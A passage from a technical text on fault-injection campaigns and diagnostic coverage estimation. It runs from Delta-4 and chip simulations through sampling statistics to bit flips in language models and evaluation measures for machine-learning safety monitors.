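Arlat and colleagues ran a classic physical fault injection campaign on a prototype of Delta-4, a European design for fault-tolerant computer networks. The prototype had four nodes, each with a host computer and a controller that linked it to the network. A controller's self-checks were meant to remove its node from the network if they found an error. The communication software was meant to keep the other three nodes working, whether or not the self-checks caught the error.

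The researchers forced pins to 0 or 1 on 86 chips in one node's controller, up to three pins at a time, while the nodes exchanged messages. Most of the faults were intermittent. The campaign had almost 20,000 runs of about five minutes each, or more than two months of continuous testing. Current sensors at the injection points showed that about 93% of the faults had produced an error. The researchers left the rest out of the coverage calculation because those faults had not tested the safety mechanisms.

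A fault counted as tolerated if the three healthy nodes kept communicating correctly. The table shows the results for three versions of the design, with the other faults sorted by how many healthy nodes dropped out.

| Controller | Software version | Tolerated | One node lost | Two lost | Three lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited self-checking | 2 | 85.02% | 8.73% | 2.80% | 3.45% |
| Limited self-checking | 2.3 | 90.32% | 7.79% | 1.05% | 0.84% |
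| Duplicated circuits | 2.5 | 99.55% | 0.32% | 0.00% | 0.12% |

The experiments helped the developers debug the communication software between versions. On the old controller, version 2.5 of the software did not perform significantly better than version 2.3, so the larger improvement, in the last row, came mainly from the new hardware.

The best version failed to tolerate 18 of 4,019 faults. Arlat and colleagues put this coverage into a reliability model and estimated that the network would run 500 to 2,000 times as long before failing as a single node would. The lower figure applies if the network fails whenever more than one node drops out at once, and the higher one if it can survive the loss of two. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to between 400 and 4,000, because coverage this high leaves few untolerated faults on which to base the estimate.

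This measure is broader than diagnostic coverage in IEC 61508 because it also counts errors that the self-checks missed but the rest of the network withstood. It suits a network that has to keep running. The steering system only has to stop safely, so raising an alarm matters more there than withstanding the error.

### Recent campaigns on chips

Fault injection campaigns on chips now rely largely on simulation, and the result can depend on the simulator. Bhowmik, Babukutty and colleagues, in *A Unified Functional Safety EDA Framework for Accurate Diagnostic Coverage Estimation*, compared two commercial fault simulators at register level. They found that the tools did not cover every possible fault, and combined them to fill the gaps. On AutoSoC, an openly available vehicle chip design for research, the combined method injected 1.31 times as many faults as the usual one and lowered the measured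 coverage from 98.36% to 97.79%. This raised the measured share of dangerous faults that go undetected by about a third, from 1.64% to 2.21%.

*PEEK* (2026) reports a larger campaign on a processor. Smaller cores check the processor's work by comparing register contents and memory accesses. For each workload, the researchers injected between 50,000 and 100,000 random faults into a gate-level model. The small cores detected more than 65% of them. About 30% had no effect, typically because the fault was in a part of the circuit that the current instruction didn't use, or in a register that the program overwrote before reading. In less than 2% of cases, the system crashed before the small cores detected anything.

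Excluding the faults with no effect, coverage is about 97% if crashes amount to the full 2% and all count as undetected. *PEEK* states that its detection is fast enough to cover over 99% of hardware faults. Both figures could be right, since the crash rate may be well below 2% and another mechanism, such as a watchdog, might catch the crashes. Detection mostly took less than 4 microseconds, whereas the time limits for ASIL D systems are in milliseconds.

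Researchers have also injected faults into the safety mechanisms themselves. *Who Checks the Checker?* (2026) tested a chip with three copies of its processor, circuits that take a majority vote on their outputs, and error-correcting codes that protect the memory. The researchers injected faults into the outputs of the voting circuits and of the decoders for the codes. In a version where the two kinds of protection did not overlap, 16.33% of the faults caused a failure, 1.59% left a latent error and the rest had no effect. In a version where they overlapped, the chip corrected 44.44% of the faults and only 0.26% caused a failure. The second version handled about 99.4% of the faults that had any effect. The remaining failures all involved a status signal that the chip sends out but does not otherwise use.

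### Putting the results back into the FMEDA

Ansys' *Fault Injection Support for IP Design Analysis* describes how engineers use the company's medini software to transfer the results. They start with an FMEDA that contains estimated coverage. They mark the circuit signals where each failure mode would show and the signals that each safety mechanism would use to report a fault. The software turns this into a list of experiments for a separate fault injection tool. After the tool runs them, the measured coverage replaces the estimates, which the software can keep in another column for comparison.

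The rest of the FMEDA stays the same. In the steering system, the main function still has 600 FIT of faults that could turn the wheels, because the campaign did not measure failure rates. But if the campaign shows that the second processor catches 98% of them instead of 99%, the residual faults rise from 6 FIT to 12. The SPFM falls from 99.4% to 98.8%, so the design misses the 99% target for ASIL D and exceeds the 10 FIT limit.

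Verification Academy's *Effective Validation Method of Safety Mechanism Compliant with ISO 26262* warns that missing the SPFM or LFM target in gate-level fault injection at the end of verification forces a return to earlier steps, which significantly increases time and cost. The designer can improve the safety mechanism or look for harmless faults among the undetected ones. The second option takes less work and is legitimate if formal analysis proves the faults safe. Relying on an engineer's opinion that they are probably harmless would put an assumption back into a figure that the campaign was supposed to measure.

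## How far a coverage figure from fault injection can be trusted

In the invented steering campaign, the second processor caught 5,346 of the 5,400 faults that produced a wrong motor command, for a coverage of 99%. The engineers injected only a sample of the possible faults, so another sample would have given a slightly different figure. Statistics can put limits on this sampling error. Injecting more faults does not remove the other errors, which come from the choice of faults and test programs.

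### How many faults to inject

Suppose a safety mechanism has a true coverage of c, and engineers test it with n dangerous faults that they pick independently and at random. The mechanism catches each fault with probability c, so it catches all of them with probability cⁿ. If c is 99%, it will catch 100 faults in a row 37% of the time, so a clean run of 100 does little to show that coverage is above 99%. A clean run is convincing only if a mechanism with lower coverage would rarely manage one. At 95% confidence, "rarely" means at most 5% of the time, so engineers need

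cⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln c

For 99% coverage, the formula gives 298.1, so the engineers need 299 faults without a miss. For 99.9%, they need 2,995. A good approximation is 3/(1 − c), so each extra nine takes ten times as many faults. If the mechanism misses one fault, the campaign has to be longer:

| Coverage to support at 95% confidence | Faults needed with no miss | Faults needed with one miss |
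|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Only dangerous faults count towards these totals. In the steering campaign, 54% of the injected faults produced a wrong command, so the engineers would need to inject about 554 faults to get 299 dangerous ones. A mechanism that barely meets its target needs a far larger campaign. If true coverage is 99.1%, engineers need about 24,000 dangerous faults to have a 50% chance of showing that it exceeds 99%.

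With 54 misses in 5,400, the steering engineers can be 95% confident that coverage is at least about 98.7%. At that value, the main function would have 7.5 FIT of residual faults instead of 6, and the SPFM would be about 99.2%. Both still meet the ASIL D targets, so sampling error does not change the result for this design. It could easily do so for a design closer to the limit, because the metric formulas use a single coverage value and don't account for its uncertainty.

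### Weighting faults by how often they occur

Suppose 90% of a chip's dangerous faults occur in its memory, where coverage is 99.9%, and 10% occur in its logic, where coverage is 80%. The true coverage is

0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 80% = 97.9%

An engineer who injects 1,500 faults into each part and pools the results will measure coverage of about 90.0%, which overstates the share of undetected faults almost fivefold. Pooling can also overstate coverage. If the logic had 90% of the faults, true coverage would be 82.0%, but the pooled result would still be 90.0%. An FMEDA avoids this error if each row has its own measured coverage, because it then weights each row's coverage by its failure rate.

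Injecting equal numbers into the two parts is a good idea, provided the engineer weights the results afterwards. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The engineer divides the faults into groups, or strata, estimates the coverage cᵢ of each, and combines the estimates using each group's share wᵢ of real faults:

c = Σ wᵢcᵢ

If the engineer instead drew 3,000 faults at random from the whole chip, only about 300 would be in the logic, where nearly all the misses occur. The standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) would be 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.13 when 1,500 faults are drawn from each part and weighted correctly. Simple random sampling would need more than 12,000 faults to match that.

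Stratification makes it harder to calculate a confidence bound. The usual textbook method assumes that sampling errors follow a normal distribution whose spread depends on the observed coverage. If the campaign has no misses, the method gives a spread of zero and puts coverage at exactly 100%, even after ten injections. *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations* (Powell, Cukier and Arlat, 1996) examines how well this approximation works for systems with high coverage. To avoid the approximation, the paper uses confidence regions, which are sets of values for the strata that are compatible with the results. It compares three ways to define such a region. One was often more cautious than the other two but was the only one practical to compute. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) adds Bayesian methods, which combine the results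 with an initial judgement about the likely coverage.

Researchers still use stratification to make campaigns smaller. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) flip bits in neural networks, where the effect of a flip depends on the number stored. They group the numbers into ranges that react similarly, and inject more faults into ranges that are common or whose outcome is hard to predict. For faults in the network's intermediate results, this took on average 44.9 times fewer injections than an earlier method. They say they aimed to reduce the number of injections and did not evaluate whether single-bit flips are realistic.

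The weights have to come from a source other than the fault injection campaign. If the logic in the example has 15% of the faults rather than 10%, true coverage is 96.9%, and injecting more faults would not reveal the error.

Engineers also need weights when one run represents several equivalent faults. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) gives the example of a program that writes a byte to memory and reads it back seven clock cycles later. Flipping a given bit has the same effect at any time between the write and the read, so one run per bit can represent seven faults. The paper's diagram shows 108 possible faults. Eight runs cover 56 of them, and the other 52 are harmless because the program overwrites the flipped bit or never reads it.

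If four of the eight runs end in failure, and those four stand for 28 of the 108 faults, then 74.1% of the faults cause no failure. Counting the runs without weighting each by the number of faults it stands for would give 50%. Schirmeier and colleagues call the share of faults that cause no failure "fault coverage". It counts harmless faults as successes, so it is broader than diagnostic coverage, and it is nearly the opposite of the simulator figure with the same name. In SYNC2, one of their real test programs, leaving out the weights reduced fault coverage from 87.07% to 53.83%. The weights matter because a value that stays in memory for longer is more likely to be hit by a bit flip.

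### The same program with different inputs

A coverage figure also depends on what the system was doing when the faults occurred. In *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, Folkesson and Karlsson (1999) tested the self-checks of Thor, a processor for use in space. They had it sort seven numbers with Quicksort, a standard sorting program, from 25 of the 5,040 possible starting orders, and injected 4,000 bit flips for each order.

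The share of faults that led to an undetected wrong result ranged from 7.80% for one starting order of the numbers to 13.67% when they started in reverse. The 95% confidence intervals were about one percentage point either way. Chance alone would typically spread 25 such estimates over about two points, so most of the almost six-point difference is real. Injecting more faults with one starting order would narrow the confidence interval for that order, but would not make its figure any more accurate for the others.

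Most of the variation came from the processor's data cache, a small, fast memory. Faults in the numbers to be sorted led to an undetected wrong result 43% of the time, compared with 3.4% for faults in other data. The self-checks could miss these faults because they looked for problems such as illegal operations and jumps to the wrong part of the program, which a wrong number need not cause. The numbers took up 20% to 26% of the cache, depending on their starting order. Folkesson and Karlsson used these shares as weights to predict the result for each order. The predictions were mostly too low, but they correctly identified the orders with the most undetected errors.

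The size of the effect varies between programs, and the results differed much less with Shellsort, another sorting program. An engineer therefore cannot add a standard allowance for workload, and has to try several inputs to see whether the choice of input matters.

Ideally, the overall figure would be an average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in service. Constantinescu (1995), in *Using multi-stage and stratified sampling for inferring fault-coverage probabilities*, proposed sampling the workload together with the location and timing of faults. Both methods require knowing roughly how often each input occurs, which may be hard to estimate for a new product or for a safety function that acts only in rare emergencies.

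### The level at which engineers inject faults

Injecting faults into software is much faster than simulating hardware, but the two can lead to opposite conclusions. *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack* (Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos, 2021) compared fault injection at three levels, using ten test programs. The software-level tests flipped bits in the values that a program's instructions use. The architecture-level tests flipped bits in the registers and memory visible to programs, with the operating system also running. The full-system tests flipped bits in a simulated processor's caches, queues and physical registers. The study measured vulnerability, the share of faults that end in a crash or an undetected wrong output, and treated the full-system result as the truth.

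Ten programs make 45 pairs. In 13 of these pairs, the program that looked more vulnerable at the two higher levels was less vulnerable in the full system.

One reason is that a fault can reach the output without passing through the program. If a bit flips in a cache after the program has finished with the data, a peripheral device may read the wrong value directly. On average, such faults made up 29% of the hardware faults that became visible outside the hardware, and 62% in one case. Neither of the higher levels can represent them.

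The researchers then added a protection scheme that duplicates instructions and encodes data so that the program can detect errors. For a program called sha, they obtained these vulnerabilities:

| Where they injected faults | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 87.4% | 26.3% |
| Architecture | 73.0% | 19.2% |
| Full system | 2.3% | 3.0% |

At the higher levels, protection cut vulnerability to less than a third of its unprotected value. In the full system, protection increased vulnerability by 30%, mainly because of crashes. The protected program took 2.1 times as long to run, which gave faults more opportunity to cause a crash. The scheme also protected only the program's own code, not the operating system calls that took up 19.5% of the running time.

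The full-system figure depends mostly on the largest cache, into which the researchers injected 2,000 faults for each version. By a rough calculation, sampling error alone could account for the rise from 2.3% to 3.0%. But a threefold improvement would still have been visible, so the main finding that the benefit at the higher levels did not carry over to the full system still stands.

Researchers accept less detailed fault injection because detailed simulation is slow. *ENFOR-SA* (2026), which describes a fault injector for neural-network hardware, notes that faster methods miss some effects visible only at register level. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) injects faults into an algorithm and states that the choice of level limits what its results can support. An engineer with time for only a few detailed runs could use them to check whether the fast method ranks the designs correctly.

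### Raising coverage with useless work

Schirmeier and colleagues show that a program can increase its fault coverage by doing nothing. Their example stores the letters "H" and "i" in memory, then reads each one and sends it to an output. The program takes eight clock cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, so there are 8 × 16 = 128 possible bit flips. Each letter has eight bits and spends three cycles in memory before the program reads it. A flip during that time corrupts the output, so 2 × 8 × 3 = 48 of the 128 flips cause a failure. The fault coverage is 1 − 48/128, or 62.5%.

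They then add four do-nothing instructions at the start. The program now takes 12 cycles, and there are 12 × 16 = 192 possible faults. The same 48 cause a failure, because memory holds nothing important during the extra cycles. Fault coverage rises to 1 − 48/192, or 75.0%, although the program is no safer. With 292 such instructions, coverage would reach 99%.

Schirmeier and colleagues show that excluding faults the program never reads is not a sufficient remedy. They replace the idle instructions with ones that read the two memory locations and discard the result. The program now reads the added faults, so they count again, and coverage returns to 75.0%.

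This can also happen by accident when engineers add real protection. The researchers had earlier protected SYNC2 with checksums and a second copy of important data:

| SYNC2 | Original | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Running time (clock cycles) | 313,132 | 10,170,140 |
| Memory used (bytes) | 264 | 496 |
| Fault coverage | 87.07% | 98.76% |
| Faults that cause a failure | 85.5 million | 502 million |

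The share of faults that cause a failure fell to about a tenth of what it was without protection. But the protected version runs for 32 times as long and uses nearly twice as much memory, so there are about 61 times as many possible faults, and the number that cause a failure rose almost sixfold. In another program, BIN_SEM2, the same protection hardly changed the running time, and the number of faults that cause a failure fell by a factor of about 1,600.

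Schirmeier and colleagues therefore propose comparing programs by the absolute number of faults that cause a failure. Let F be this number, w the number of possible faults, and g the tiny probability that a given bit flips in a given cycle. The chance of one flip during a run is about gw, and the chance that it causes a failure is F/w. Two flips in one run are so unlikely that they can be ignored. The probability that a run fails is then

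gw × F/w = gF

The number of possible faults cancels out, so padding has no effect. Engineers who inject only a sample of the faults have to scale up the result. If f of the N faults they test cause a failure, they estimate F as w × f/N.

The count assumes that both versions do the same job equally often. This suits a steering controller that repeats its calculation every few milliseconds. If SYNC2 instead ran non-stop, the protected version would fail less often per hour, but only because it would complete far fewer runs. The count also assumes that every bit of memory is equally likely to flip, and leaves out faults elsewhere in the processor.

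A similar correction applies to the protected version of sha. If vulnerability rises by a factor of 1.3 and each run takes 2.1 times as long, the program will have about 2.7 times as many failures per run. Even if the rise in vulnerability was sampling error, the longer running time would still roughly double the failures per run.

Diagnostic coverage in IEC 61508 is harder to inflate this way because it counts only dangerous failures, and a bit flip during an idle cycle is never dangerous. But a large, well-protected memory can still raise it, just as needless trips can raise SFF. The absolute failure count has the same role here as the rate of dangerous undetected failures in IEC 61508 or the PMHF in ISO 26262. Arlat and colleagues likewise insist that engineers must combine coverage with the rate at which faults occur to describe a system's dependability.

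Runs without an effective fault can also dilute the results of tests on AI systems. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes an experiment with faults in the software tools that AI agents call. Of 450 runs, 55 received no fault, often because the agent never called a tool. The faults lowered the agents' task scores by 60% with these runs included and by 67% without them. Excluding these runs is also imperfect, because the agents in them had lower scores even when there were no faults.

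### Why a checker's coverage does not transfer

Some checkers look for the effects of design errors in another component, either instead of hardware faults or in addition to them. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, argue that coverage is a property of the checker and the checked component together, although suppliers may quote it as a property of the checker alone.

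In their example, a component calculates the sine of a number, and a checker raises an alarm under certain conditions, including when the result is above 1, which is impossible for a sine. If a bug makes the component return 1.3, the checker catches it, but if a bug makes it return 0.5 when the answer is 0.84, the checker accepts the result because it looks plausible. The checker's coverage is therefore 100% if the component fails only in the first way and 0% if it fails only in the second.

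Most components fail in a mixture of ways. Suppose a checker catches every impossible result but only 10% of plausible wrong ones. The table shows its coverage for two invented components.

| | Impossible results | Plausible wrong results | Checker's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 95% of failures | 5% of failures | 95.5% |
| Component B | 20% of failures | 80% of failures | 28% |

An engineer who measured 95.5% coverage with component A and assumed the same for component B would expect 4.5% of B's failures to go undetected, but the true share is 72%.

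Coverage can also change when someone improves the component. Suppose component A fails 1,000 times in a million uses, and the checker misses 45 of these failures. The developers then fix a bug that caused 900 of the impossible results. The checker still misses 45 failures, but there are now only 100, so its coverage drops from 95.5% to 55%. If the fix also introduces ten new plausible errors and the checker misses nine of them, it will miss 54 failures in total. Popov and Strigini point out that a more reliable component can make the whole system less safe in this way.

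They also warn against averaging coverage over types of input. Suppose a component receives easy and hard inputs equally often. Easy inputs cause 1% of its failures, and the checker catches 99% of those. Hard inputs cause the other 99%, and the checker catches 60% of those. Weighting the two rates by how often each type of input occurs gives 79.5%, but the checker catches only 60.4% of all failures. The rates should instead be weighted by each type's share of failures, which may be unknown until the component has been in use for some time.

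Popov and Strigini show mathematically that coverage can in principle take any value from 0 to 1 in a new setting, though they consider the extremes unlikely. They do not show how much coverage usually changes. They call for researchers to compare coverage from fault injection with coverage in real operation, which would help answer that question.

For some hardware faults, a coverage figure from fault injection should hold well in real use. To test a computer against cosmic rays, engineers can expose it to stronger radiation of the same kinds, spread over the chip in the same way. Faults then occur more often, but there is no reason to expect the mix to change. One exception is radiation so strong that a second fault arrives before the computer has dealt with the first. Engineers can check for this by comparing the time between faults with the time the computer needs to respond.

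Software bugs are at the other extreme. Some researchers insert typical bugs into competing products and rank the products by how well they cope. Popov and Strigini object that each product already has its own bugs, which may not resemble the inserted ones, so the best product could come last. They reject the common belief that such tests rank products reliably even when the coverage percentages are wrong, unless specific evidence supports it.

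### What fault injection can still do

Fault injection is still a good way to find defects in a safety mechanism. If the steering system's second processor misses every fault in one group of circuits, the designer has found a problem worth fixing, even if those faults are rare in practice. Popov and Strigini also accept a standard set of faults as a minimum test. An assessor could reject any product that fails to handle them, without treating a pass as proof of a particular coverage.

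A coverage claim is also easier to discredit than to support. If a mechanism misses five of 100 randomly chosen dangerous faults, its coverage is very unlikely to be 99%, because a mechanism with that coverage would miss five or more less than 1% of the time. Supporting the 99% claim takes at least 299 faults and reasons to believe that the faults and the workload resemble those in service.

Engineers can make a campaign more useful to others by publishing separate results for each part of the system and each type of input, along with the number of faults each result is based on. Folkesson and Karlsson mention as an advantage of their method that engineers can change the weights without injecting more faults if the inputs in service differ from those expected. A customer who uses the same chip for a different purpose could do the same, as long as the campaign included the faults and inputs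 that matter for that purpose.

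## Coverage of hardware faults and monitors in machine-learning systems

A neural network runs on ordinary chips, so engineers can inject faults into its hardware and sort the results much as they would for the steering controller. But a network also makes mistakes when its hardware has no faults, because of what it learned in training. Designers can add a separate component, called a monitor, to catch these mistakes while the network runs. Monitors have their own measure, which closely resembles diagnostic coverage.

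### Bit flips in language models

A network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers the network multiplies by, and the intermediate results are called activations. A bit flip can corrupt a weight, an activation, or a register that the chip uses for the arithmetic.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the registers of a graphics processor (GPU) while it ran each of six small language models, the largest with 3.2 billion weights. In each run, the output stayed the same, the program crashed or reported an error, or the model produced different text without warning (a silent error). A single changed token (a word or part of a word) counted as a silent error, even if the text still made sense.

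On average, 21.7% of runs with one flip ended in a crash or a silent error, as did 85.6% of runs with eight flips. The second figure is close to the 85.9% expected if each flip caused failures independently, which is 1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸.

In a further 3,000 single-flip runs per model, the researchers found 200 silent errors. The paper does not make clear whether this count is for each model or for all six combined, but its results for individual bits fit only a combined count. On that reading, about 1.1% of runs had silent errors, and roughly 95% of the flips that had any effect led to a crash or an error report.

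That figure has the same form as diagnostic coverage, but most of this detection wasn't designed for safety. More than 90% of the crashes came from the GPU's ordinary checks for things like illegal memory addresses. A corrupted address often points to memory the program isn't allowed to access, so the GPU stops the program. The GPU has no such check for corrupted numbers, which caused 89% of the silent errors. In one case, a bit flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. The 95% figure also counts every crash as a good outcome, which is reasonable for a chatbot but not for a network that is steering a car.

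In each of the three model families, the larger model had fewer crashes and silent errors than the smaller one. Two sizes per family are too few to extrapolate to the far larger models in current products.

Researchers can also report the results of a fault-injection campaign as lost accuracy. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped bits in the weights or activations of three models with 4 to 9 billion weights, injecting ten faults, one at a time, for every test question. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on mathematics and programming tasks. We can't calculate coverage from these figures because they don't show how many faults would have been detected.

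The effect of a fault also depends on the workload. In a multiple-choice test, only the first token of the answer counts. On one set of science questions, faults in the arithmetic for that token lowered average accuracy from 76.3% to 73.4%, while faults in the arithmetic for later tokens lowered it only to 76.2%.

The two campaigns' results also differ on which part of a model most needs protection. Huang and colleagues found that the last three or four layers were the most sensitive, while Chai and colleagues found that the first layer was the most sensitive in the largest model they tested. Both findings may be right, because one campaign measured lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the other counted erroneous outputs. A designer who can protect only a few layers should run a campaign on the specific model and task.

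### Permanent faults in a GPU

Many of the silent errors in the study by Chai and colleagues came from the most significant bit of a number's exponent. Flipping that bit changes the number by many orders of magnitude, so checking for implausibly large values appears to offer protection with little extra computation. Its effectiveness depends on whether real faults resemble single bit flips.

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent stuck-at faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU. Most of the researchers work at NVIDIA, which makes such chips. They ran 63 short programs that use the same kinds of arithmetic as neural networks, which took over three million simulator hours. Half of the corrupted values were zero. Only 1% were infinities or "not a number", the special codes that software checks often look for. Among the values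 with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had just one flip, and the exponent was affected least often.

A check for the special codes would therefore miss nearly all the corrupted values. It might still detect a larger share of faulty chips, because the average silent case had about 24,000 corrupted values and detecting one would raise an alarm.

The campaign produced about 25,000 silent corruptions and 28,000 hangs or detected errors. Detection was therefore about 53%, below the 60% minimum for low coverage in IEC 61508. The gap between this and the 95% for language models may be due to differences in the faults, programs or levels of injection the two studies used. Neither study weighted its faults by how often they occur. Operators can look for permanent faults with periodic test programs because those faults stay in place, whereas a bit flip leaves nothing to find afterwards.

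Designers of specialised chips can build in better detection. *Safe-NEureka (2026)* describes a neural-network accelerator for satellites with a redundant mode that detects and corrects faults. Its evaluation injected 100,000 faults per scenario and classified the outcomes as no effect, corrected, hang or wrong result, categories similar to those used for the steering processor.

### Errors that the network learned

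A fault injection campaign compares each output with the fault-free output, so it doesn't count a network's own mistakes, just as it wouldn't count a programming error in the steering controller. For the tasks they scored by accuracy, Chai and colleagues also deliberately excluded such mistakes by choosing test items that a model reliably got right without faults. The smallest model solves only 1.14% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, but its fault injection runs used one that it could solve. On this task, some of the models still gave the right answer in about 60% of runs with eight flips. That is a respectable result for the hardware, but it doesn't cover the problems a model cannot solve.

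A weak model can look robust to faults because it has little accuracy to lose. Huang and colleagues found that faults had little measurable effect where a model scored close to chance. On a two-choice test in several languages, one model scored 53.2% without faults and never less than 52.2% with them.

A hypothetical failure rate illustrates how much rarer silent errors from hardware faults can be than a model's own mistakes. Suppose a GPU suffers 1,000 FIT of register bit flips. If 1.1% of them end in a silent error, that is 11 FIT, or one silent error in about 10,000 years of continuous use. The largest model in the study gets about 74% of the GSM8K problems wrong on a healthy GPU. Perfect coverage of hardware faults would eliminate the silent errors but would not reduce the model's own mistakes. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on such problems, but hardware coverage does not measure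 those either.

Repeating a computation and comparing the results, the usual remedy for hardware faults, doesn't catch learned errors. Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token of an answer twice and comparing the copies, much as the second processor repeats the steering calculation. This would catch a brief bit flip in one copy but not a learned error, because the error would appear in both.

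### Measures for a monitor

A monitor has to check for other signs of trouble. Suppose a network finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. A monitor might stop the car if the images lose contrast, as they would in fog, or if an object suddenly appears from one image to the next.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for such monitors. An engineer first has to define two scores for what happens after each output of the network, one for safety and one for progress with the task, which they call the mission. The measures are then differences between averages over many situations:

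Safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

Residual hazard = safety with a perfect network − safety with the monitor

Availability cost = mission score without the monitor − mission score with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network on its own. In the simplest version, every wrong output that the monitor accepts counts as one unit of harm. Safety gain is then the share of all inputs on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects its output. Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the output, and availability cost is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects it anyway. The ratio

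safety gain / (safety gain + residual hazard)

is the fraction of the network's errors that the monitor catches. It has the same form as λDD / (λDD + λDU), the formula for diagnostic coverage.

Availability cost corresponds to needless trips, which SFF counts in a device's favour. These measures report them separately as a loss, so a reader can see whether a monitor catches errors only because it rejects nearly everything.

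Guerin and colleagues stress that the results hold only for the network and operating conditions tested. Popov and Strigini made the same point about checkers in general.

### Wrong outputs and accidents

The definition of harm can change the result completely. Guerin and colleagues evaluated each of two monitors twice, first by the network's errors and then by what happened to the vehicle. The last column gives the ratio above.

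| Monitor | What counts as harm | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detection | A wrong detection | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
| Pedestrian detection | A collision | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |
| Drone landing | An unsafe zone that the monitor accepts | 0.805 | 0.195 | – | 81% |
| Drone landing | A poor final choice of landing place | 0.108 | 0.212 | – | 34% |

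In the pedestrian test, a simulated car drove through a city until someone stepped out from between parked cars. The simulation ran 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare or missing parts of the image. Judged by wrong detections, the monitor did well and had little downside, but it cut availability by 80%. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so a single false alarm lost all the remaining driving time.

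The 50% figure for collisions is based on only eight runs, about 15% of the total, that had an accident without the monitor. The monitor prevented four of those accidents. With so few accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the share prevented is wide, from about 16% to 84%.

The drone monitor shows that a needless rejection can be dangerous. In an emergency, a network picks out possible landing zones in a photograph of the ground. The monitor examines each zone again at higher resolution and rejects any that seems to contain a road or a building. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. Rejecting a good zone can therefore bring the drone down in a worse place, and for some images the safety gain was negative. In the terms of IEC 61508, the rejection would look like a safe failure because it triggers the protective action needlessly, but it can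 still cause harm, as can the airbag that inflates without a crash.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Later papers have used these measures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them to evaluate a monitor for automated driving. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies the simple version to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

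Three monitors together check a neural network that detects runways in images. The first checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the network was designed for. The second checks whether the image's brightness, colour saturation and two other properties are normal for the training images. The third compares values from inside the network with those it produced when it detected runways correctly in training.

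The table shows results for 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the training data. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Aircraft position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
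| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The network was wrong on about a fifth of the images. Its outline had to match the true one closely to count as correct, so some of these errors are probably runways that it found but outlined badly.

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors but also rejected 39% of the correct outputs. Among the images that the system still accepted, the error rate was 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The monitor of internal values alone reduced the error rate to 18.1% and rejected only about a tenth of all images. The other two did little better on this test than rejecting images at random.

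Those two monitors, however, are meant to reject unusual conditions whether or not the network copes with them. The ordinary test images contained few of the disturbances that the image monitor is designed to detect, so Dario and colleagues repeated the test with blur, fog, noise and other disturbances. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the image monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. Under the lightest noise, it still rejected almost every image, although the network was right on 68% of them. The researchers consider a high rejection rate acceptable for abnormal images because such images are rare.

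The monitor of internal values caught a smaller share of errors as the noise increased, falling from 20% on ordinary images to 6% under the heaviest noise. A single coverage figure would hide that difference, and an average would depend on how much noise the engineers chose to include.

Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use, and their figures support this. The remaining hazard is also a problem, because the system still accepts a wrong output for about one image in ten.

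### When the network improves and the monitor does not

Developers often retrain a network after its monitor is finished. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated this for a car driven by a learned controller, with a separate safety monitor that triggers emergency action when it detects a hazard. They observed that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective. A round of training could even make the car as a whole less safe while making the controller safer. Popov and Strigini's argument about checkers suggests that this may happen when training removes mostly dangers that the monitor would have caught and adds a few that it misses.

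Terrosi and colleagues describe their work as an initial exploration, and a simulation can show that the effect is possible but not how common it is. The result still gives developers a reason to test the controller and monitor together after every update instead of carrying over the old coverage figure. The need is even clearer for a monitor like the one that checks a runway detector's internal values, because retraining changes those values and makes the record of what is normal outdated.

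### What the standards require of AI

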